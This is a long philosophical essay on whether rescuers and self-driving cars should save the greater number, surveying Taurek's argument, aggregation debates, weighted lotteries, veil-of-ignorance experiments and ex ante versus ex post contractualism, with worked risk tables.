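In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) tested this reasoning on a choice between one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. Taurek held that the second stranger may keep his arm rather than save the first. If that permission extends to everyone, a bystander who could save either without losing anything himself may save the arm and let the first stranger die. Parfit thought hardly anyone would accept this. The natural explanation is that only the person who would lose the arm has the permission. Friendship can excuse a rescuer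 for a similar reason, because losing someone he loves is a heavy loss to him. A mild preference for an acquaintance is not an excuse. A rescue machine would suffer neither kind of loss, so these permissions don't apply to it.

Parfit answered the point about sums by starting with one person. Someone can sensibly judge that fifty minor headaches would be worse for him than one migraine, although he would never feel all fifty at once. If fifty people each have one such headache, they suffer about as much in total as he would, and "sum of suffering" means the same in both cases. C. S. Lewis had claimed that a million fellow sufferers add no pain to what one person can feel, because nobody feels the total. Parfit replied that Lewis might as well have required someone to feel the total at a single moment, and then a long illness would involve no more suffering than its worst second.

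Taurek also supported step 4 by arguing that David would not be a bad person for wanting the rescuer to save him, so his rescue cannot be the worse outcome. Parfit answered that a decent person may prefer the worse outcome when the better one would require too great a sacrifice from him.

These replies show that the idea of a larger total makes sense, but Taurek could still deny that rescuers must care about it. Parfit's last argument is that saving the five gives everyone equal weight, because each person counts for one and so more people count for more. But a committee that acts only when its members are unanimous also gives each of them equal weight, and it ignores the size of the majority. Equal weight therefore rules out favouring David for who he is, but doesn't settle how to combine the claims of the six people.

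### The extra person

Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to justify saving the greater number without adding up different people's claims. Scanlon, a contractualist, holds that a rule is acceptable only if no individual could reasonably reject it, and he does not let groups object on behalf of their members. *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* (Doggett 2009) explains their argument with three people. If Alan alone needs a medicine, the rescuer must give it to him. If Bob needs it too and there is enough for only one of them, their claims balance and the rescuer may save either. Now suppose Christine also needs it, and she and Bob could share a dose, while Alan would need all of it. If the rescuer may still save either side, Christine can complain that he is deciding just as he would if she weren't there. Alan's claim counted and Bob's balanced it, so hers should at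 least break the tie. Christine is therefore the person wronged, which gives Anscombe an answer.

Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, describes the procedure as balancing each person against one person on the other side, then saving the side that has someone left over. Otsuka objects that this already compares groups. Suppose a rescuer can save either Alan or both Bob and Christine. Bob's claim only ties with Alan's, and so does Christine's. Christine makes a difference only when the rescuer considers her together with Bob, and then he is comparing one person with two.

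Doggett denies that Taurek's view ignores Christine. Once she joins Bob, a rescuer who goes to Bob must save her as well. If a fourth person, Diane, joined Bob and Christine, a rescuer who always saves the larger group would still go to the same place, and nobody would say he was ignoring Diane. Scanlon has to say that Christine makes the wrong kind of difference, but that assumes the conclusion he wanted to prove.

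Another argument, which Kamm proposed and Iwao Hirose later reworked, uses only two comparisons. It is worse if Bob and Christine both die than if Bob alone dies. From an impartial view, Bob's death is exactly as bad as Alan's. So it is worse if Bob and Christine die than if Alan dies. Taurek would reject the claim about Alan and Bob, since the two deaths are not at all alike to Alan. But rejecting it is awkward for him, because the most obvious reason to toss a coin between two strangers is that their deaths would be equally bad.

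Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, uses a principle of equal consideration, under which a rescuer should not give up more for one person than for another. A rescuer who saves Alan instead of Bob and Christine gives up two lives for his sake. Bob and Christine can each ask why the rescuer would give up two lives for Alan but not one for them. Taurek would deny that two lives are a greater loss than one, so he would not accept this argument either.

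Taurek's defenders also face a problem in cases with more options. In Otsuka's *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, a rescuer has a drug that can save any one of three people, Alan, Bob or Christine. He then finds a herb that stretches the drug to save any two. Saving Alan alone would now be wrong, because the rescuer could save Alan and somebody else. He then learns that the only pair he can save is Bob and Christine. A follower of Taurek has to say that saving Alan alone is permissible again. Otsuka finds this surprising but not contradictory, since the objection to saving Alan alone was only that the rescuer could save another person with him.

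None of these arguments would force Taurek to give up his position, but to keep it he must deny that two strangers' deaths are worse than one other stranger's from any standpoint that matters to a rescuer. This denial is much harder to believe than the claim it is meant to undermine, that the rescuer should save the greater number.

### Coins, lotteries and the larger group

A weighted lottery would favour the five without taking away the one person's chance. The lottery could use a wheel with six equal segments, one for each person. The boat would go to the person whose segment comes up and pick up everyone else on the same rock, so the five would have a five in six chance of rescue. Doggett reports that Jens Timmermann thinks rescuers must hold a lottery of this kind. It is attractive because each person contributes one segment and nobody adds up losses.

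The rules differ a great deal over many rescues. Suppose a rescue service faces the choice between five people and one person 60 times.

| Rule | Survival chance of each of the five | Survival chance of the one | Expected deaths per choice | Expected deaths over 60 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3 | 180 |
| Lottery weighted 5 to 1 | 5/6 | 1/6 | ⅙ × 5 + ⅚ × 1 = 1⅔ | 100 |
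| Always save the larger group | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60 |

Compared with always saving the larger group, the lottery saves about 10 of the 60 people who are on their own, and about 50 people from the groups of five die instead. The coin saves 30 of the people who are on their own, and 150 people from the groups of five die instead.

Scanlon objects to the lottery because the rescuer has already given the lone person's claim its full weight by balancing it against the claim of one of the others, and then has no reason to hold a lottery as well. Parfit grants that a chance is worth something even to someone who loses. When the choice is between two strangers' lives, tossing a coin has no downside, so it is worth doing. When the choice is between one person's life and another's arm, a toss would give the second person a chance to keep his arm, but half the time the first would die for it, and most people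 would not toss the coin. Parfit thinks a lottery between five lives and one would also risk too much. It is bad luck to be on the rock with fewer people, but a lottery would make more depend on luck without removing that bad luck.

However, the number of extra deaths expected from tossing a coin depends on the sizes of the groups. With 101 people on one rock and 100 on the other, a coin raises the expected deaths only from 100 to 100.5, and it gives 100 people a chance of rescue they would otherwise not have. With five against one, it raises the expected deaths from one to three to give one person a chance. John Broome thinks fairness requires equal chances for people with equal claims, but he weighs fairness against the lives lost and would save the five. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, also looks for a position between always saving the greater number and always tossing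 a coin. He argues that people can accept that numbers matter without being committed to always saving the greater number. A pre-set rule could reasonably use a coin for groups of nearly equal size, but someone would have to define "nearly equal".

Taurek argued that it would be unfair for the five to ask David to pay his share of a rescue service that will save them and not him. He suggested that a service David helps to fund should toss a coin. Parfit replied that if David's subscription was supposed to protect his umbrella, the same reasoning would require a coin toss between the umbrella and five lives. He thought the five should pay David's share instead. According to course notes from Pomona College, Taurek accepted that a boat's captain should go to the larger group if the islanders who bought the boat had agreed to this beforehand.

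### Whether lives can be compared

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue that lives cannot be compared, and they apply this thesis to every optimising program. They think such programs conflict with the norms of a constitutional democracy, including those that German lawyers express as a ban on offsetting lives. They accept that people will then face dilemmas in which they incur guilt whatever they do.

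If their thesis covers rescues, it leads to Taurek's conclusion. A lifeboat crew that may not compare lives has no reason to prefer the five, and even a weighted lottery is suspect because its odds depend on how many people are in each group. *A New Taurek Problem* raises this difficulty for critics of utilitarianism, who usually want to rule out adding up different people's gains and losses, which seems to commit them to agreeing with Taurek.

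But the reasons Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld give support a narrower thesis. They argue that benefits to other people cannot outweigh the violation of someone's fundamental rights. A boat crew that goes to the five does not violate the sixth person's right to life. He has a claim to rescue, but so does each of the others, and the crew cannot meet all six claims. The case is different when a car swerves onto the pavement to save five careless pedestrians, because the man it hits was safe until it swerved. Someone can therefore object to the swerve without objecting to the crew's choice.

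Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also appeal to what John Rawls called the separateness of persons. Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians treat a society as if it were one person. A patient may sensibly accept a painful operation because he gets the benefits. If doctors hurt him to spare other patients, those patients get the benefits, and nothing makes up for his pain. Otsuka traces philosophers' suspicion of adding up different people's claims to Rawls, and follows it through Thomas Nagel to Scanlon.

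In the rescue, the survival of the five would not compensate David for dying, nor would his survival compensate any of them. Since somebody will bear an uncompensated loss wherever the boat goes, the separateness of persons gives the crew no reason to prefer David or to toss a coin. *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* goes further and argues that the separateness of persons favours counting lives. Someone who wants both fudge and chocolate is better pleased with both than with either alone. Likewise, a rescuer who cares about each person separately should want as many of them as possible to live. If he is just as content with one survivor as with five, he seems to care only that somebody survives, and to treat the people as interchangeable means to that end.

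In *Frances Kamm* (Voorhoeve, 2009), a published conversation, Kamm says that her strict constraint on harming people has nothing to do with refusing to count numbers. If a rescuer can protect either one person or five from having their rights violated, and needn't mistreat anyone to do it, she says he should protect the five. Her constraint expresses a status that everyone shares. If people could permissibly kill one person to prevent five murders, everyone, including the five, would be the kind of being whom others may use in that way. Even a man who has planted a bomb that will kill five people may not kill a sixth to stop it.

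Kamm limits which lives a rescuer may count. She would not give an organ to a doctor rather than a janitor because the doctor will go on to save five patients. But suppose a surgeon has several organs, and five of the people who need them are across a river that he is too weak to cross. She would let him favor a patient who could carry the rest across after receiving the first organ. The five need what the surgeon is distributing, whereas the doctor's patients need something else. On her view, a lifeboat's choice should depend on how many people are on the rocks, and not on whom they might save next week.

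### Deaths against injuries

A machine will often have to choose between a death and several injuries. Taurek's critics can't just compare numbers in these cases as they do when only lives are at stake, because most people think numbers stop mattering when one harm is sufficiently more serious than the others.

Scanlon's standard example, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is an accident at a television station. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room with equipment on his arm and is receiving very painful electric shocks. The station is showing a World Cup match with an hour left to run, and the staff can free him at once only by interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought they must free Jones immediately, however many people were watching.

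Full aggregation, which adds up all harms whatever their size, gives a different answer if the audience is large enough. If an hour of shocks is a million times as bad as missing part of a match, Jones has to wait whenever more than a million people are watching. Alastair Norcross accepts this kind of conclusion even for deaths, arguing in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that enough headaches would be worse than a death. He supports the claim with the example of speed limits. A lower limit would save lives, yet most people prefer to travel faster. If many small conveniences can outweigh some deaths on the roads, it is hard to insist that headaches could never outweigh a death.

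Someone who rejects this might think Taurek was right that pains in different lives don't add up. Parfit suggests instead that people may want to help Jones because he would be the worst off, which is a concern about fairness that doesn't require rejecting sums. He tests this by comparing one person with arthritis who is going blind with a large number of blind people who are developing arthritis. Anyone left without help will have both conditions, so nobody would be worse off than the rest, and the intuition that the single person must come first is much weaker. Parfit also suggests that the side with the most suffering may not have the most urgent claim. The staff could free Jones first and still agree that the viewers' total disappointment was greater.

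Partial aggregation is an attempt to respect Jones's claim while still letting the numbers count. Horton (2021) introduces it in *Partial aggregation in ethics* with two common judgments. Many people think you should save some large enough number of people from paralysis rather than one person from death, but many also think no number of people saved from a migraine would justify letting the one die. On partial aggregation, paralysis is serious enough to count against a death, so enough cases of it can outweigh one, but a migraine is not, so migraines add nothing to the total.

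A case from Doggett shows why Kamm wants such a limit. Fred and George will die without a medicine, and the rescuer has enough for only one of them. George needs slightly less than Fred, so saving him would leave enough to save Helga's finger. If every claim breaks ties, the rescuer must save George because of Helga's finger. Kamm thinks it would disrespect Fred to take away his chance of life to save a finger. But if Helga would otherwise lose both legs, it seems that the rescuer should save her legs and George's life. Doggett asks how big a loss has to be to break a tie, and suspects that people call a loss big enough only after deciding that it should break the tie.

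Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* reports a test from Alex Voorhoeve that does not depend on the verdict, along with some rivals. Under this test, Helga's loss counts against Fred's death only if she may avoid that loss rather than save a stranger's life. She may not let a stranger die to keep her finger, so the finger does not count. Most people think someone may let a stranger die to keep an arm, so an arm does count. Victor Tadros instead explains the limit by saying that a death on the other side cancels the duty that a threatened finger would normally create. Voorhoeve's test is easier to put into a pre-set rule, but it depends on judgements about what people may do for themselves, which vary.

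Refusing to add claims together does not work when the harms are unequal. Otsuka imagines a rescuer with three pills and four patients who cannot move any of their limbs. Each of the first three would regain the use of both arms from one pill and gain nothing from more. The fourth would regain the use of one limb with each pill.

Suppose a rescuer compares people only one against another and has three pills to divide among four patients. A pill restores two limbs to any of the first three patients but only one to the fourth. Giving the fourth patient two pills is therefore better than giving him three, one is better than two, and none is better than one. But with all three pills he would regain three limbs, while each of the others could regain at most two. A rescuer who won't add up the benefits to the others must then prefer giving him all three pills to giving him none. Whatever plan the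 rescuer chooses, another is better. A program that worked this way would never settle on an answer, or would choose whichever plan it checked last.

Otsuka admits that ordinary judgements about numbers also produce a cycle. Button A spares one person an afternoon of excruciating pain. Button B spares two other people slightly less pain, button C spares four people slightly less again, and so on to button Z, which spares about 34 million people a very mild pain. Each button looks better than the one before it, yet most people would press A rather than Z. Otsuka suggests that people may be overlooking how much very small differences in pain matter morally. Someone who aggregates fully can avoid the cycle by accepting that Z is better than A, which defenders of Jones want to deny.

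### Partial aggregation over many choices

Horton (2018) argued in *Always Aggregate* that all versions of partial aggregation face a dilemma when groups of people combine. To use invented numbers, suppose a death weighs 100, total paralysis 90, a lost arm 30 and a broken wrist 10, and a claim counts only if it is at least a fifth as heavy as the heaviest claim on the other side.

A rescue machine can prevent either forty broken wrists, weighted at 10 each, or ten lost arms, weighted at 30 each. A broken wrist is serious enough to count against a lost arm, so the machine favours the wrists by 400 to 300. Then two people who will otherwise die, weighted at 100 each, join the people with the wrists, and one person who will otherwise be paralysed, weighted at 90, joins the people with the arms. A claim must now weigh at least 18 to count against the paralysis, so the wrists no longer count and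 the total for that side falls to 200. The arms still count against a death, so the total for the other side rises to 390. The machine switches to saving the arms, even though the people who joined the other group were more numerous and had more serious claims.

A machine could avoid this result by matching claims against one another in turn, as in sequential claims-matching, a version of partial aggregation developed by van Gils (2019). But matching can lead to the other half of the dilemma. With the same numbers, one death outweighs forty broken wrists because the wrists do not count, and ten lost arms outweigh one death. If the two winning groups are combined, and so are the two losing groups, one side has a death and ten lost arms, and the other has a death and forty broken wrists. If the two deaths cancel, the wrists outweigh the arms, so the two losing groups together defeat the two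 winning ones.

Hart replies that the dilemma is neither fatal nor a true dilemma. All versions of partial aggregation take the personal perspective seriously, which counts in its favour, and what a person can ask for depends on who else needs help. Someone with a broken wrist might reasonably press his claim against someone losing an arm but withdraw it when a stranger faces paralysis. The machine's second decision looks strange only next to the first, since anyone who accepts these weights already thinks that ten lost arms and a paralysis outweigh two deaths.

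*Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (Horton 2020) gives the more troubling argument for a standing rule, based on risk and repeated decisions. Suppose a machine must repeatedly choose between sparing one person a migraine and removing a one-in-a-million risk of death from another. It seems reasonable to prevent the migraine, since the risk is tiny. After a million such choices with different people, the machine has prevented a million migraines, but the expected number of deaths is one. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one death is about 63%. Yet partial aggregation forbids letting one person die to prevent any number of migraines.

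Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the same trouble arises even when no risk is involved. Using the earlier weights, a machine might first choose to save ten arms instead of one life, and then be able to save forty wrists instead of the ten arms. By taking the better option each time, it lets somebody die to prevent forty broken wrists, which it would have refused to do in a single step.

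Wu thinks the mistake lies in the principles that connect single choices to a series, because they also conflict with other intuitions, including intuitions about what people may do for themselves. Suppose a man refuses to give up his arm to save two strangers. Later he gives up the same arm to save one other stranger. Each choice seems permissible, but if he had faced all the options together, it would have been wrong to save one person when the same sacrifice would have saved two. If a series of permissible choices can add up to something a person could not permissibly choose at the start, the migraine case may be another example of this rather than a refutation of partial aggregation.

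This is a good defence of someone who makes choices one at a time. It is less helpful to someone setting a rule in advance, who chooses the whole series at once and can work out the expected total. If she applies partial aggregation to each decision separately, she will knowingly accept some deaths over the years in return for preventing minor harms. If she applies it to the total, no amount of convenience could justify the expected deaths, and she would have to make cars drive very slowly. Full aggregation avoids this choice because it gives the same total whether she adds up each decision or the whole series. But it would also require her to leave Jones in the transmitter room until the match was over if the audience were large enough.

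## The argument that a rule set in advance benefits everyone

Someone who writes a rule before any crash may not need to add up different people's losses at all. If the minimise-deaths rule lowers each person's own risk, everyone has a selfish reason to want it, including the few people it will eventually kill. Taurek himself accepted that a boat's captain should go to the larger group if the islanders had agreed to this beforehand. The argument extends his concession to people who never agreed but would have had reason to:

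1. Before a crash, nobody knows whether they will be among the people a rule saves or the people it kills.
2. The minimise-deaths rule gives each person a lower chance of dying than any other rule would.
3. So each person has reason to accept the rule in advance (from 1 and 2).
4. If each person has reason to accept a rule in advance, the authorities may impose it, and machines may follow it when the time comes.
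5. So machines may follow the minimise-deaths rule, even when it kills someone who would otherwise have lived (from 3 and 4).

A German government commission on self-driving cars considered a version of this argument in 2017, and philosophers had been debating its steps for decades before that.

### Sixty crashes a year

Suppose a million people share the same roads. Sixty times a year, a self-driving car is heading for five of them and can avoid them only by swerving into one other person. Whoever the car hits dies, and everyone is equally likely to be in any of the six positions.

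| Rule | Deaths per year | Each person's risk per year | Each person's risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | 300 | 3 in 10,000 | 1.5% |
| Toss a coin | 180 | 1.8 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Swerve | 60 | 0.6 in 10,000 | 0.3% |

Swerving saves 240 more people a year than staying on course and cuts everyone's risk by four fifths. Real forced choices would be far rarer, which would lower all the risks but leave their order unchanged. When everyone is equally exposed, the second premise follows from arithmetic. If D people die each year out of N, each person's risk is D/N, so the rule with the fewest deaths is also the safest rule for every individual.

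The third step needs a little more support, because people care about more than their chance of survival. A pedestrian might prefer cars that never mount the pavement, even if his overall risk were somewhat higher, because he could then protect himself by staying on it. Still, most people would probably give up that assurance to cut their risk to a fifth.

### Thomson's track workers

Thomson used similar reasoning in *The Realm of Rights* (1990) to explain why the bystander may turn the trolley. Suppose six men maintain the track, and each morning they draw lots to decide which of them will work alone on the side track. Before the draw, each man has a 5/6 chance of working on the main line. If a trolley runs away there that day, his chance of dying is 5/6 if nobody would turn it and 1/6 if somebody would. So in the morning, all six men are better off if a bystander would turn it, including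 the man who is about to draw the side track. Thomson thought this advantage mattered in itself. She did not claim that the men had consented, and she thought the consent they would have given added nothing to the advantage.

This makes the verdict in Switch depend on how the workmen came to be where they are, which the story leaves out. If the foreman sends the same man to the side track every day, turning the trolley would never be good for him. Yet most people who approve of throwing the lever never ask how the workmen were assigned.

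The explanation also seems to permit too much, since it would justify pushing a man off the footbridge. If the six men drew lots to decide who would spend the day repairing the footbridge's railing, each would have five chances in six of being on the track below. Before the draw, all six would therefore benefit if a stranger would push the man on the bridge. By 2008 Thomson had concluded that the bystander may not turn the trolley, partly because the workman who would be killed had not agreed to die.

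### When some people are always the one

Road users do not all have the same chance of being the person on their own or one of the five. Suppose that 100,000 of the million people are cyclists, and that the person on their own is always a cyclist while the five never include one.

| | Risk per year if cars stay on course | Risk per year if cars swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 100,000 cyclists | 0 | 6 in 10,000 |
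| Each of 900,000 other people | 3.3 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Total deaths | 300 | 60 |

The totals are the same as before, but the second premise is now false. A cyclist who understands the figures has no selfish reason to accept the rule, so the argument cannot justify it to him.

This example is extreme, and the argument can hold even when risks are quite unequal. A person gains from the rule whenever he is more likely to be among the five than to be the one. If cyclists, who are a tenth of the population, were among the five as often as anyone else, they would gain as long as they made up fewer than half of the lone victims. At exactly half, swerving would leave a cyclist's risk unchanged and reduce everyone else's by almost nine tenths.

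The truth of the second premise therefore depends on who is usually alone on the road. A nurse who cycles home from a night shift is more likely to be the one person, while children who walk to school together are more likely to be among the five. These differences may not average out.

A manufacturer might answer that cyclists gain from self-driving cars overall. If the cars reduced a cyclist's risk from ordinary collisions by 10 in 10,000, he would be safer than he was with human drivers, even with the added risk of 6 in 10,000 from swerving. But he would be safer still if the cars did not swerve into him. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) quotes the principle behind the manufacturer's argument from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve. The principle supports an option that has "higher expected utility for every person than every other alternative", where expected utility is the average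 value of a person's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Cars that swerve meet this condition when compared with human driving, but not when compared with self-driving cars that don't swerve.

### The veil of ignorance

Everyone would agree again if the cyclists did not know that they were cyclists. In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi proposed that a moral judgement about society is the choice a person would make if he had an equal chance of being anyone in it. If u₁, …, uₙ measure how well life goes for each of n people, that person would choose whatever maximizes the average, (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n.

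Someone who chose in this way would have one chance in ten of being a cyclist. His risk of dying would be 0.6 in 10,000 if cars swerve (0.1 × 6) and about 3 in 10,000 if they stay on course (0.9 × 3.3). He would choose swerving, as everyone did when they shared the danger equally. But no actual cyclist is any safer. In the original argument, people really do not know which position they will occupy, but here the cyclist knows he rides a bicycle and has to pretend he doesn't. He can fairly ask why a choice he would make under that pretence should decide what happens to him.

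The pretence may make him impartial, but an impartial person need not want the highest average. Harsanyi's average is the same whether 60 deaths a year all fall on cyclists or everyone shares the risk of them, and an impartial person might well care which it is. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond made this kind of objection to a second argument of Harsanyi's, which tried to derive the adding up of utilities from axioms of rational choice. If one of two people must receive something that they cannot share, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright, although the total benefit is the same. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, quotes John Broome's verdict that the equal-chance argument assumes a view about the nature of morality without supporting it.

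Rawls used a veil of ignorance to reach a different conclusion. As *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* explains, people behind his veil choose principles of justice without knowing their place in society, so they cannot favour themselves. According to James, Rawls thought that a gamble with known odds was the wrong model for a choice about someone's whole life. People behind his veil do not know the odds, so they cautiously pick the society whose worst position is least bad. Rawls believed that only this choice could show the people in that position that they were getting their due.

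Rawls designed his veil of ignorance for the basic institutions of a society, and it is hard to apply to cars. If a position means a person's final outcome, the worst position is death under either rule, so a cautious chooser has no preference between 300 deaths and 60. If it means a person's level of risk, the worst position is 6 in 10,000 when cars swerve into cyclists and 3.3 in 10,000 when they stay on course. The chooser would then keep the cars on course, and 240 more people would die each year. Caution about risk favours swerving only when everyone is equally exposed.

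### Experiments behind the veil

Psychologists have tested what people choose when they imagine such ignorance. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) reported seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. In the Footbridge version, they asked some participants to imagine being equally likely to be any of the six people, which meant a five-in-six chance of being on the track, and to say what they would want done. They then asked these participants the ordinary question of whether it is acceptable to push the man. Participants who had done this exercise approved of pushing more often than those who had not.

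Huang and colleagues found the same kind of shift in a medical dilemma, in a choice between a more and a less effective charity for a real donation, and in a policy question about self-driving cars. They also showed that the effect did not come merely from thinking about probabilities, from taking another person's perspective or from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure or answer one has just considered.

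In a follow-up about a ventilator shortage, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people which policy they would want if they did not know whether they were younger or older (*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, 2021). The exercise moved people towards saving younger patients, both in the first study of 414 participants and in the same team's replication with 1,276. Huang and colleagues report that it reversed older participants' opposition to favouring the young.

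These results are good evidence that imagined ignorance changes people's judgements. *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, by Greene, Huang and Bazerman, also argues that the results support consequentialism, which is much harder to accept. Older people have a personal stake in who gets a ventilator, so the exercise may well have corrected a bias there. A participant who reads about Footbridge has no stake in it, so his reluctance to push cannot be selfish. The exercise asks what he would want for himself if he might be any of the six, and a person thinking about his own survival has little reason to care whether a trolley or a stranger's shove would kill him. Those who believe in a constraint think that this difference matters, and they will see the exercise as distracting people from it.

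The Footbridge exercise also gives everybody equal odds, so it shows what people want when the second premise is true, but not what they would say to a cyclist for whom it is false. People who imagine not knowing their own position also don't always choose the largest total. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* reports experiments in which people who did not know their own position in a group tended to choose a principle that made an AI assistant help the worst-off member.

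### Whether an earlier interest binds anyone later

Even if everyone faces the same risk, a defender of the argument still has to justify the fourth premise to the person in the swerving car's path. He had reason to welcome the rule when it was set months earlier, but he is now about to die because the car is following it.

Ronald Dworkin tested this kind of reasoning with a painting. Suppose that on Monday a man does not know what his painting is worth and would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. Nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have agreed on Monday. Dworkin concluded that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. An actual agreement does bind the people who make it. A man who buys fire insurance cannot reclaim his premiums just because his house never burned down, even though he would have been better off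 without the policy.

Governments could ask for actual agreement from people who buy self-driving cars, but not from everyone else on the road. Children can't consent, and if adults can refuse only by staying at home, their going out hardly counts as consent.

A better reply for the defender of the rule is that the man in front of the car has benefited from it, whereas the owner of the painting got nothing from the bargain he would have made. The rule protected the man on every day when he might have been one of the five, and it seems unfair to take that protection and then reject the rule on the one day it goes against him. This reply doesn't rely on an imaginary agreement, and it is probably the most plausible defence of the fourth premise.

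But the man received the benefit whether he wanted it or not, and a visitor on her first day in the country has hardly received any. Fairness usually requires people to pay a tax or take a turn at some task in return for a shared benefit, and it is much less clear that it can require them to give up their lives. The defender could say that the rule only permits the car to swerve and demands nothing of the man, who may jump out of the way if he can. Yet he is entitled to a justification for that permission too, and the fact that the rule made him safer last month is a weak one if swerving would otherwise seriously wrong him.

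### Prospects and outcomes

Under Scanlon's contractualism, a rule is acceptable only if no individual could reasonably reject it. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, distinguishes two views about when to measure an individual's objection. Ex ante contractualists measure objections in advance and discount each possible harm by how unlikely it is to happen to that person. Ex post contractualists measure them after the fact, by the full harm that somebody suffers. Aaron James, Rahul Kumar and Johann Frick defend the ex ante view. Sophia Reibetanz and Michael Otsuka defend the ex post view, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve have also argued for attending to the people who will in fact lose.

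Scanlon started with the second view and later moved to the first, crediting Frick. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), he also writes that his two particular contributions to the subject "may well have been mistakes". The first of these was to build a specific moral theory on the idea of justifying actions to others.

Frick's main example is a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. The first vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of their legs. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. To show how the ex ante view works, Rüger assigns a value of 10 to a healthy life, 8 to a life with a paralysed leg and 0 to death. The first vaccine is then worth 8 to each child, and the second is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99.

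On the ex ante view, we should choose the second vaccine, as most people would. On the ex post view, it seems we should choose the first, because the second will kill about a thousand children, and any one of them has a stronger objection than a child who has to walk on crutches. The same reasoning counts against air travel, bridge building and any road on which cars go fast enough to kill. James gives this as a reason to prefer the ex ante view, since otherwise most public policy would be hard to justify.

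Frick supports his choice by imagining a case in which one child, Clara, is the only patient. If she took the second vaccine and was unlucky, she would have no complaint, because it was the better bet for her. Frick sees no reason why a child among a million should have a stronger complaint than Clara just because it was nearly certain that some child would die. He thinks that anyone who considers the complaint stronger for that reason is adding up what would happen to different children in different possible worlds, which contractualists are not supposed to do.

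Reibetanz gives an example that counts against the ex ante view. A hundred labourers are about to work in a field with one unexploded mine, which will seriously injure one of them. The only person who can remove it will catch pneumonia if she goes out, and the injury is ten times as bad as the pneumonia. An ex ante contractualist multiplies the injury by each labourer's 1 in 100 chance, finds that each labourer's claim is a tenth as strong as hers, and permits her to stay at home. Reibetanz objects that everyone already knows somebody will be hurt, and that not knowing who it will be is no reason to discount the injury. James suggests treating the case as an easy rescue, in which the labourers face a substantial danger and nobody discounts their claims by the exact odds. That gives the right answer, but it abandons the discounting that made the ex ante view attractive.

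Rüger presses the objection with a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of thick glass. The villain will either shoot at the ordinary box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose glass will stop the bullets but leave the people inside scarred for life. If the boxes are transparent and Zeta is in the ordinary one, contractualists of both kinds would spare her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. If an unharmed life is worth 10, a scarred life 9.5 and death 0, each hostage's prospects are worth 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante view therefore lets one person die to spare 25 people their scars. Rüger cannot see why it should matter whether the glass is opaque.

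Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve explain this reaction in "Decide as You Would with Full Information!" The person choosing does not know who is in the ordinary box, but she knows that she would spare them if she could see them, whoever they were, so she should spare them now. The same reasoning is a problem for the argument about cars. A rule-maker does not know who will be alone in front of a swerving car, but she can ask what she would permit if she did. If she would permit the swerve anyway, she does not need the argument that the rule benefits everyone. If she would forbid it whoever the person was, her ignorance seems a poor reason to allow it.

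### What the two views say about cars

In the vaccine and glass-box cases, one side faces death and the other a smaller harm. But when the choice is between five lives and one, somebody dies under either rule, so an ex post contractualist finds equally strong objections on both sides. To choose between them, he needs the argument that an extra person should break a tie, which Otsuka and Doggett have disputed. The ex ante view avoids this difficulty when everyone is equally exposed, because each person prefers the rule that gives them the lower risk.

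Suikkanen combines the two views. On his account a person can object after the fact both to the harm he suffered and to the risk he had to live with. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith, Smith can object to the risk even if the gun does not fire, and to the harm as well if it does. Someone killed under the rule to stay on course could object to his death and to a yearly risk of 3 in 10,000, while someone killed by a swerve could object to his death and to a risk of only 0.6 in 10,000. The objection to staying on course is slightly stronger, so the cars should swerve, and reaching this conclusion does not require counting deaths. The same reasoning rules out swerving in the cyclists' case. However, Suikkanen does not fix how much the risk should weigh. He allows that some version of his view will fit whatever the right answers turn out to be, so the view can't settle a disagreement about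 what those answers are.

The ex ante view also gives strange results when people's prospects conflict. Each cyclist can object that swerving raises his risk by 6 in 10,000, and each of the other road users can object that staying on course raises his by 3.3 in 10,000. Contractualists compare individuals one at a time, so the cyclist's objection is stronger and the cars should stay on course. If there were 200,000 cyclists, each would face a risk of 3 in 10,000 from swerving, and each of the other 800,000 people would face 3.75 in 10,000 from staying on course, so the cars should swerve. On this view, the cars should swerve into cyclists once cyclists make up more than a sixth of the population, even though swerving kills 60 people and staying on course kills 300 however many people cycle.

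Frick concedes that contractualism goes too far in some conflicts of this kind. He imagines spending money either on rescuing one trapped miner or on reducing the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for a thousand others, which would save 20 lives on average. The trapped man has the strongest individual claim, but Frick thinks that at some point the greater loss of life must count for its own sake. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could make the same exception whenever their view gives an unwelcome answer, and that a theory with so many exceptions explains very little. For a rule about cars, Frick's concession matters more than this dispute, because the argument from everyone's advantage was meant to justify saving more people without adding up their losses, and even Frick, who defends it, thinks we sometimes have to add them up.

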